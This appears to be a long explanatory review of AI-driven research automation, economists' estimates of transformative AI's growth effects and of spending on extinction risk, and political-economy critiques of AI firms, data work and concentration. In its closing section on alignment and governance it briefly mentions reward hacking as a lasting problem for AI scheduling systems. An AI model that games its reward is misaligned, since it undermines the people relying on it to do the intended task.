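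Tests of research skill give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. They also cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's judgment and execution. Benchmark questions differ from the problems companies face when training real models, and newer models may do better. But if AI stays much weaker at some parts of research than at others, those parts could become bottlenecks.

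Kaplan's December figures concern the computing power bottleneck. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in model capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than $10^{26}$ operations. Public estimates of that training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders may have underestimated algorithmic progress. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A small final training run may follow many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024.

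These measurements suggest that the loop is getting stronger, but none shows that it can already sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve if they had twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little without more computing power, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would probably achieve much less than their number suggests.

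## How have mainstream economists treated transformative AI and catastrophe?

Transformative AI would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. When the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked into this in 2015, he found little about it in modern macroeconomics. Economists have since produced estimates that AI's effects will be small, started a research programme on very large effects, and made a few calculations of how much risk of extinction people should accept.

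### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, noted that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940. This need not speed up growth across the whole economy, because people need food as well as electronic output, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

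An economy might make only information and handicrafts, and get better only at making information. If the two are substitutes, spending shifts to information as it gets cheaper, and growth approaches that sector's fast rate. If they are complements, spending shifts to handicrafts, and growth falls towards that sector's slow rate.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and devised seven tests of whether the American economy was approaching one. If it were, for example, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Five of the seven tests were negative. Real wages grew by 1.1% a year between 2000 and 2013, compared with 1.8% between 1960 and 1990. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century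 or more away.

Tests like these could miss an explosion until quite late. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, and the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles in size. Output would become infinite in 50 years, but after ten years growth would be only 2.5%, as in an ordinary good decade. It would pass 20% only five years before output became infinite. The tests also reflect how well past computers could replace workers, and better AI could change that. Nordhaus meant the tests as a running record of the evidence, and they are better suited to that than to forecasting.

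### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effects task by task. His paper first appeared in 2024, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, is the published version. It uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

$$\text{productivity gain}=\text{share of GDP from affected tasks}\times\text{average cost saving}.$$

If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy by 14%, it frees 0.05 × 14% = 0.7% of the economy's resources. Spread over ten years, that is 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

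Acemoglu's own estimate is also about 0.07 points a year, according to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It is so low because he judged most tasks that current AI can help with to be low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. The same review cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who also started from the tasks AI can do but got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how many tasks companies can profitably automate and how quickly they adopt AI. If AI halved the cost of half the economy's tasks within ten years, the formula would give a 25% gain, or about 2.3 points a year.

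The formula also counts each saving only once. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ones. It suggests that AI might let more fields of science make discoveries with computing power, which could double productivity growth. This objection seems right, because Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate for AI that makes some office work cheaper over a decade but doesn't account for AI that does research.

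### A research programme

In March 2024, economists held a workshop on transformative AI at Asilomar in California, which led to a draft research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024). The draft included two questions about safety for economists: how to weigh AI's economic benefits against its risks, possibly including extinction, and how economists could help align AI with what society wants. The later version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), lists safety risks as one of nine "Grand Challenges", alongside subjects such as growth, income distribution and the concentration of decision-making power.

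The same three economists organised a conference at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists. The conference led to a book of sixteen studies, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). According to the editors' introduction, they asked contributors to suspend disbelief and assume that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed.

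The contributors reached very different conclusions from that assumption. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages could fall to the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, with labour's share of income approaching zero. Benjamin Jones finds that experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet warn that if AI passes on information perfectly, people will have less reason to produce it. Only the last chapter, by Charles Jones, is mainly about extinction. The book is evidence that economists now take the question seriously, but not that they expect transformative AI soon, since the contributors were required to assume it exists.

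A public statement in July 2026 went further, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios's *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Acemoglu supported the statement and spoke of an urgent need to "redirect AI" so that it benefits workers and society. He could do so without changing his estimate of small productivity gains, because he could still worry about who receives them.

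### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030, and predicted economic growth overall and under particular levels of progress.

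In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outperform any freelance software engineer, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual American growth in the late 2040s.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
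|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A growth rate of 3.5% would be high for the United States, but not unprecedented. Economists were very unsure about it, with a typical range of 1% to 7%. Under rapid progress, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs.

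Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger than those invited and had published less in leading journals. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit how fast companies could use AI. Some mentioned that large numbers of people might stop working, or that unrest, war or even an existential catastrophe could reduce output. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic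 Effects of AI*, the respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still mean much in such a world.

The growth models used in AI safety predict much faster growth than the survey respondents did because they start from what AI could do if people used it everywhere. Feedback loops then speed up growth, which reaches 20% a year in Trammell and Korinek's example of full automation. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. The survey respondents mostly started from past growth and adjusted it. The rapid scenario described what AI could do, but respondents had to judge how much of it companies and governments would use.

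Slow adoption explains economists' forecasts for 2030 better than their forecasts for 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s and only 3.5% in the late 2040s. If slow adoption were the only obstacle, growth should rise more over those twenty years. Many economists therefore seem to expect lasting obstacles, perhaps the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive, so better measurements of AI's abilities would settle only part of the dispute.

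### What interest rates might reveal

Financial markets offer another kind of forecast, made by people who lose money if they are wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list interest rates among the possible signals of AI-driven growth. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether the AI is safe or deadly. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save now. If they save less and borrow more, interest rates rise.

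In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate is

$$r=\rho+\theta g+h,$$

where $\rho$ measures impatience, $g$ is the growth in consumption that people expect, $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and $h$ is the yearly chance of extinction. With $\rho=1\%$, $\theta=1$, 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected 20% growth, it would be 21%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%. According to this argument, long-term rates of 2% or 3% mean that savers expect neither.

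The main objection is that interest rates reflect only what traders believe, and most traders may have given transformative AI little thought. The few who expect extinction can't easily correct rates, because they benefit from a trade only if it pays off early enough for them to spend the money. Fear of AI can also push rates down, since workers who expect to lose their jobs may save more.

If bond traders shared the surveyed economists' views and were certain of rapid AI progress, they would expect growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5%. In the model above, this would raise interest rates by only one percentage point. Low rates might therefore mean that traders doubt AI would change the economy much, even if they expect very capable AI.

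### How much to spend on avoiding extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones treats the risk of extinction as economists treat any other risk of death. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

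People should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. If $s$ is the share of income they spend, this implies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times V.$$

Here $\eta$ is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. For the other two inputs, Jones suggests an effectiveness of at least 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives

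$$0.01\times 1\%\times 180=1.8\%.$$

This would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP, even if people care only about themselves and ignore future generations.

The full model calculates effectiveness from assumptions about how spending reduces the risk. Only one of its main inputs, the value of a life, has much evidence behind it.

| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without any spending | 1% | A guess, well below the median of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers |
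| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | A guess |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | A guess |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years | A guess |
| Value of a life | $10 million | American government practice |

With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The answer is so much higher than 1.8% because effectiveness comes out at 0.275 instead of 0.01. The formula becomes

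$$0.275\times 0.67\%\times 102\approx 0.188,$$

which corresponds to an $s$ of 15.8%. The value of life is about 102 instead of 180 for three reasons. People will have ten fewer years left when the danger arrives, they care somewhat less about the future than the present, and they miss each dollar more when they are already giving up so much.

The best level of spending doesn't always rise when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best level falls to 7.2% of GDP, because money achieves less. If it would remove 80%, the best level also falls, to 12.5%, because people need to spend less to reduce the risk. Halving the initial risk lowers the best level to 8.3%, while adding one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

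Sometimes people should spend nothing. This happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, or approximately when

$$\xi\times T\times \text{WTP}<1.$$

$\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and $T$ is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if money were only a fifth as effective, which would lower the left side to 0.6.

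Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, letting the initial risk range from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove range from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third. These results depend on the ranges he chose, and nobody has measured how much a safety programme would reduce the risk of extinction. He makes a good case that removing a 1% risk would be worth a lot of money, but it is much less clear that anyone knows how to reduce the risk by spending trillions of dollars.

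### Growth against survival

In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked whether people should accept the danger at all. His summary describes a scenario in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.

Under the 2025 paper's assumptions about how people value consumption, a longer life can justify much more risk than higher consumption can. If someone with 40 years left values her life at 180 years of her current consumption, each year of life is worth 4.5 years of that consumption. Doubling her consumption would raise this to only 5, because extra consumption matters less to her the more she has, so she would accept at most a 10% risk of death for it (1 − 4.5/5). Even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year to only 5.5 and justify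 a risk of at most 18%. But if AI doubled her remaining life to 80 years, she would accept a risk of up to 50%, assuming she cared equally about every year.

The main objection is that a fixed, one-time risk leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Suppose AI would double people's remaining lives but has a 20% risk of killing everyone if adopted today. For a woman with 40 years left, taking the risk now gives 0.8 × 80 = 64 years on average. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 2%, waiting gives her 10 + 0.98 × 60 = 68.8 years, so she should wait. Future generations would gain even more from waiting than she would, though an older or sicker person might still prefer to go ahead.

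Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have studied how growth affects the risk of catastrophe. As Jones summarises their work, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. If so, it may be best to speed up growth and get through the dangerous period sooner. For example, if the period lasts 50 years and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving it. If faster growth shortens the period to 25 years, the chance rises to 78%.

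Faster growth improves humanity's chance of survival only if it doesn't raise the risk in each year. If the danger comes from new technologies, doubling the pace may just bring the same inventions in half the time. A 2% annual risk for 25 years leaves about a 60% chance of survival, about the same as a 1% annual risk for 50 years. The faster path could even be worse, because safety researchers would have only half as long to prepare for each new technology.

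## How do AI ethics scholars analyse the firms and markets behind AI?

Charles Jones calculates how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth, as if society made one decision and everyone shared the results. Many AI ethics scholars first ask who gets to decide. A chatbot's answers depend on servers that the developer may rent from a larger company, text that other people wrote, workers who rated earlier answers, and a supply of chips, metals and electricity. Scholars who take the political-economy approach study who owns these inputs, who does the work, who bears the burdens and who sets the rules.

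The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is one of the main centres for ethics research on AI firms and markets. In *Artificial Power*, the institute's report on the industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) write that people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. Scholars who take this approach collect contracts, interviews, court records and ownership figures. They interpret this evidence using theories of capitalism or empire, but readers can accept the figures without accepting the theories.

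### Computing power

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, attributes the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s mainly to data and computing power that a few large technology companies controlled, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Universities need those resources too, so the companies gain influence over what outsiders can learn about AI.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured part of this in the journal *Science* in 2023. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives their figures:

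| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

Companies dominate much more in building large systems than in publishing research, since most of the conference papers in 2020 had no industry co-author. But the gap in resources is very large. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, about as much as American federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021.

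These figures support Whittaker's claim about who has the resources, but they don't show that resources mattered more than ideas. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, came out of basic research at Google in 2017. Better algorithms also contributed more to recent progress than computing power did, according to Kaplan's figures from Anthropic. Still, Google and Anthropic could pay for researchers and experiments that few universities could afford.

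Developers without data centres of their own depend on cloud companies. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how Microsoft supplied OpenAI with cheap computing power in return for commitments to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and share future revenue. By 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of that revenue. In a simple case, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company gets its $10 billion back as revenue, pays only the cost of running the servers, and owns part of the developer.

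Money can pass through several companies and return to the first. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. In one loop they found, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Each company may want what it is paying for, so the loop doesn't prove that anyone is inflating demand. But if one of them got into trouble, the others could lose a customer or an investor.

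In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match OpenAI's latest for a fraction of the computing cost, which might have made the cloud companies less important. The AI Now Institute argues that these companies benefit in either case. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it gets cheaper, people will use much more of it. The second claim depends on how much demand grows as the price falls. If the cost of an answer falls by 90%, total spending on computing will fall unless people ask for at least ten times as many answers.

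### How concentrated is the industry?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates or collects the index for each stage of AI production.

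| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, the cloud companies that worry the AI Now Institute have more competitors than their suppliers do. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls this "asymmetric interdependence", because American cloud companies rely on Asian factories, which rely on foreign equipment.

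The low figure for models may understate how concentrated the market is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly. The index also counts companies as separate even if one has invested heavily in the other. If a company with 19% of the market and one with 15% acted together, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 15 = 570, to about 1,720.

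Cen and colleagues measured concentration by counting companies' connections instead of their sales, and found that the best-connected tenth of companies had about 80% of the connections. Their count gives a small partnership the same weight as a large investment. They also began their search with 36 model developers, which makes those developers more likely to appear central. They conclude that concentration is rising, and the top tenth's share has trended upwards. But the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same level of concentration has also risen, which suggests that concentration is falling.

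### What open models leave concentrated

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that "open" AI is less open than it sounds. Even if a company lets anyone download its model, running it for many users or training a rival still takes a lot of computing power.

Open-weight models have nevertheless become serious competitors. According to Akimitsu, Chinese ones accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. A customer who finds one host too expensive can run the same model with another, which isn't possible if the developer keeps the model to itself. Open release therefore weakens the developer's hold over its customers. But every host still needs chips, and a single company supplies about 86% of the specialised ones that AI uses, so open release does little to reduce that company's power.

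### Personal data

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff describes how Google began to profit from records of its users' behaviour in the early 2000s. Google needed some of these records to improve its search results. It used the rest, which Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, to predict which advertisements people would click on, and advertisers paid to benefit from these predictions. Better predictions required more data, so companies began collecting it from phones, maps and homes. Zuboff argues that they then started to steer people's behaviour, because the surest way to predict what someone will do is to influence it. A recommender system rewarded for clicks has the same incentive to change its users' opinions.

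The writer Cory Doctorow objects that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies say about their power to persuade, and that monopoly explains more of their success. Users also get something in return for their data. In an experiment that Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published in 2019, the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give up the service for a month. This shows that people value Facebook, but not that they would agree to the data collection if they could have the service without it.

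Zuboff's theory fits some AI businesses better than others. The AI Now Institute describes how Meta can use AI to produce and test advertisements cheaply, and to make them look like ordinary posts by drawing on users' photos and videos. This closely matches the theory. Chatbot developers, in contrast, mainly need training material, which companies increasingly create for that purpose. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, give the example of Phi-4, a language model whose training text was about 40% synthetic, meaning that other AI systems had helped to generate it. In another project, 923 people recorded 3,670 hours of first-person video to train AI systems.

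A company's advantage can be smaller than the amount of data passing through it suggests. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson mention that people sent 100 billion messages a day on WhatsApp in 2020, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them.

### Data workers

People have to label images, rate chatbots' answers and remove violent material before an AI system is fit to use. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who did such work online, often in tasks that took a few minutes. Customers saw the software but not the workers. Workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks, and a platform could close their accounts without explanation, though many workers liked choosing their own hours. Gray and Suri expect this kind of work to continue, because each advance in automation creates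 new tasks that machines can't yet do.

A later survey by Wilson and colleagues covered 134 data workers in Kenya, 62 of whom earned less than $200 a month. Workers also reported getting no compensation for exposure to graphic material. They answered an online questionnaire, so they may not be typical. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied 19 American content moderators, who spent almost five hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Eleven of them earned at least $90,000 a year, or $7,500 a month. Both samples are small and the jobs may differ, but these eleven earned more than 37 times as much as the 62 Kenyan workers, and lower prices in Kenya don't make up for that gap.

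Most such studies rely on what workers say. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) also draws on the companies' own documents. European data protection law lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can apply elsewhere if the data enters or leaves Europe. Moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used this law to request their employment contracts and confidentiality agreements from the outsourcing companies that employed them. The workers had signed these agreements without getting copies, and their contracts didn't tell them what the work would involve. The study covers only four cases, and five of its seven authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, but its evidence is hard to dismiss as biased testimony because the employers supplied it.

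Outside scrutiny can improve working conditions, at least for a time. Tighanimine and colleagues describe how Fairwork, a project that rates employers, assessed the outsourcing company Sama. Sama at first met none of Fairwork's standards. It then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its next score fell to 3.

Defenders of low-paid data work often argue that it beats the alternatives. This can be true even when companies keep most of the gain. Suppose a moderator's next best job pays $150 a month and her work is worth $1,000 a month to the companies that use it. At a wage of $200, she is $50 better off and the companies gain $800, or 94% of the total. The extra $50 is enough for her to accept the job, but how the gain is split depends on bargaining power, which political economists study. The companies could pay her $500 and still profit, but they can also threaten to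 move the work elsewhere. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, the data company Scale AI left Kenya and Nigeria without warning its workers or paying them.

### Minerals and electricity

In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford argues that AI is an extractive industry that takes minerals, energy, labour and data from places and people who get little in return. She visits a lithium mine in Nevada to make the point that AI, which companies often describe as a "cloud", depends on mined materials.

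Training Meta's Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model, took 21.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues cite. That is about as much as 2,000 American homes use in a year, and about one part in 200,000 of the country's annual generation. The industry's total use matters much more. Akimitsu reports that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, though these figures include data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

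Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that large data sets have also brought benefits, such as better flood warnings and faster drug discovery. A political economist would ask whether these benefits reach the people who are harmed. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI put temporary turbines in Mississippi, and their neighbours bore an externality whether or not they used xAI's products. According to one report collected by Cen and colleagues, xAI agreed with the state to remove all the turbines by July 2027.

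Crawford's account fits minerals less well, because states rather than technology companies control much of the supply. Akimitsu finds that refining is usually more concentrated than mining. Most cobalt, for example, comes from mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but China refines 79% of it. China also produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024.

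Losing the supply of a mineral is a greater danger than paying more for it. If gallium made up 0.01% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip only 0.09% more expensive, but a complete loss of supply could stop production of the chip. Akimitsu argues that countries could reduce their dependence on concentrated supply by building refineries, since the concentration comes mostly from where companies process minerals rather than where the minerals are found.

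### Who pays for the research?

Tobacco companies spent decades funding scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) ask whether large technology companies have a similar influence over research on AI ethics. They searched public information about computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company.

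Abdalla and Abdalla found that 58% of the ethics researchers whose funding history they could trace had received company money, the same share as among AI researchers in general. They could not find the funding history of another 16 ethics researchers. If none of these had received company money, the share would be 39%, and if all had, it would be 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and graduate funding, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had some financial tie, but this broad measure counts a summer internship the same as a large research grant.

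Financial ties alone don't show that money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that researchers who need grants will choose questions that funders like, and that repeated contact with a company's view of ethics makes it seem natural. They don't claim that companies intend to influence academics. Whittaker draws a parallel with the Cold War, when the American military paid for much university research and dissenters suffered for it. There is more direct evidence of pressure within companies. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers.

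Some of the strongest criticism of the industry has come from people it employed. Gray, Suri and Crawford all worked for Microsoft's research division when their books appeared. Timnit Gebru was also at Microsoft in 2018 when she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. Ahmed and Thompson's research group at MIT receives grants from Microsoft and IBM. Company money evidently doesn't silence every critic, but nobody can count the studies it may have discouraged researchers from proposing. Better evidence could come from checking whether researchers who narrowly won company grants later diverged in their topics and conclusions from those who narrowly missed them.

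Influence can also come from prestige. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI papers with company authors get about twice as many citations as others. Other researchers may be following the companies' lead, or the company papers may be more useful because their authors had better equipment.

### Promises and profits

Several writers in this tradition also argue that the industry's power depends on exaggeration. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe "AI" as a marketing term that makes ordinary automation look like intelligence and helps employers justify worse jobs. Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and no prospect of any, citing OpenAI's $5 billion loss.

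A company's overall loss is poor evidence for that claim. If a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion after running costs, the model is profitable, but the developer will report a loss if it spends $5 billion on the next one in the meantime. By the AI Now Institute's own account, Meta uses AI to sell more advertising at little extra cost, which is a profitable use. The claim that AI doesn't work well is also weaker now, since recent models can outperform people at some research tasks.

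The argument about power doesn't depend on the argument about hype. Brennan and colleagues say that their objections hold "whether or not the technology even works well". If AI works, whoever controls it gains more, so it matters more who controls it.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao takes the argument about power furthest by comparing companies such as OpenAI to colonial empires, which seized resources, exploited labour and justified both as a civilising mission. Her reporting on low-paid workers in Kenya and on communities that opposed data centres in Chile is evidence of who bears the burdens of AI development, but the comparison with empires is her interpretation. Although it highlights how little say those people had, AI companies don't rule territory or raise armies, and governments can still regulate them.

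Brennan and colleagues think that companies have weakened this check by presenting regulation as an obstacle to innovation and to winning a race with China. They add that talk of artificial general intelligence makes the companies' plans seem inevitable, and some critics say the same of warnings about AI risk. Governments have still acted against large companies. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and in 2025 the British competition authority gave itself the power to consider stricter rules for Google's search business, including its AI features. But such cases are slow, and according to the AI Now Institute, Google was already building its Gemini model into search before the American court had decided on a remedy.

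## Can the economic and the political-economy accounts both be right?

Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI system to choose between two rotas for its workers. The unpredictable rota is worth $100,000 to the company and costs the workers $60,000. The regular one is worth $70,000 to the company and $10,000 to the workers. An economist who studies delegation would ask whether the system picks the rota its owner wants, while a political economist would ask why the owner gets to choose.

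In this case, the workers are worse off when the system serves its owner better. A faulty system that picked a rota at random would cost them $25,000 on average, while a perfectly obedient one would cost them $60,000. The workers would gain $70,000 from a switch to the regular rota and the company would lose $30,000, so in theory they could pay the company to switch. The first welfare theorem relies on trades like this, but workers without savings can't make them.

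### Aligned with whom?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix builds this distinction into the principal-agent framework in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He argues that a system can be misaligned because its objective is wrong, because people can't see enough of what it does, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. He calls the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system its "shareholders", whether or not they own stock, and calls the people it affects its "stakeholders". He thinks misalignment is worst when these are different people.

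His main example is software that predicts crime from arrest records. Arrests partly reflect where the police already patrol, so the software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests. Better data might give a more accurate measure of crime, but the residents would still have no say in whether the police use the software.

Economic models usually settle this question before the analysis starts. In Perrier (2026), *Post-AGI Economies*, a version of the first welfare theorem for economies with highly capable AI, somebody must decide in advance whose welfare counts and which principal $\pi(d)$ each AI delegate $d$ acts for. The delegate's divergence from its principal is then

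$$D(d)=U_d-W_{\pi(d)},$$

where $U_d$ is the delegate's objective and $W_{\pi(d)}$ is the principal's welfare. If the warehouse system wants exactly what the company wants, $D$ is zero however badly the workers do. The workers' welfare does count in the theorem's test for efficiency, but if they can't pay, the unpredictable rota still passes, because a switch would leave the company worse off. Perrier points out that an outcome can be efficient under one decision about who counts and inefficient under another, and the theorem can't make that decision.

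LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than of engineering alone. He is right that no training method can decide whose interests a system should serve. But if the workers took over the warehouse and voted for the regular rota, they would still need a scheduling system that followed it, and reward hacking would be as much a problem for them as for the company. The two accounts therefore answer different questions, and a good outcome requires answering both.

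### The critics' case against safety research

Questions that are compatible in theory can still compete for money and attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

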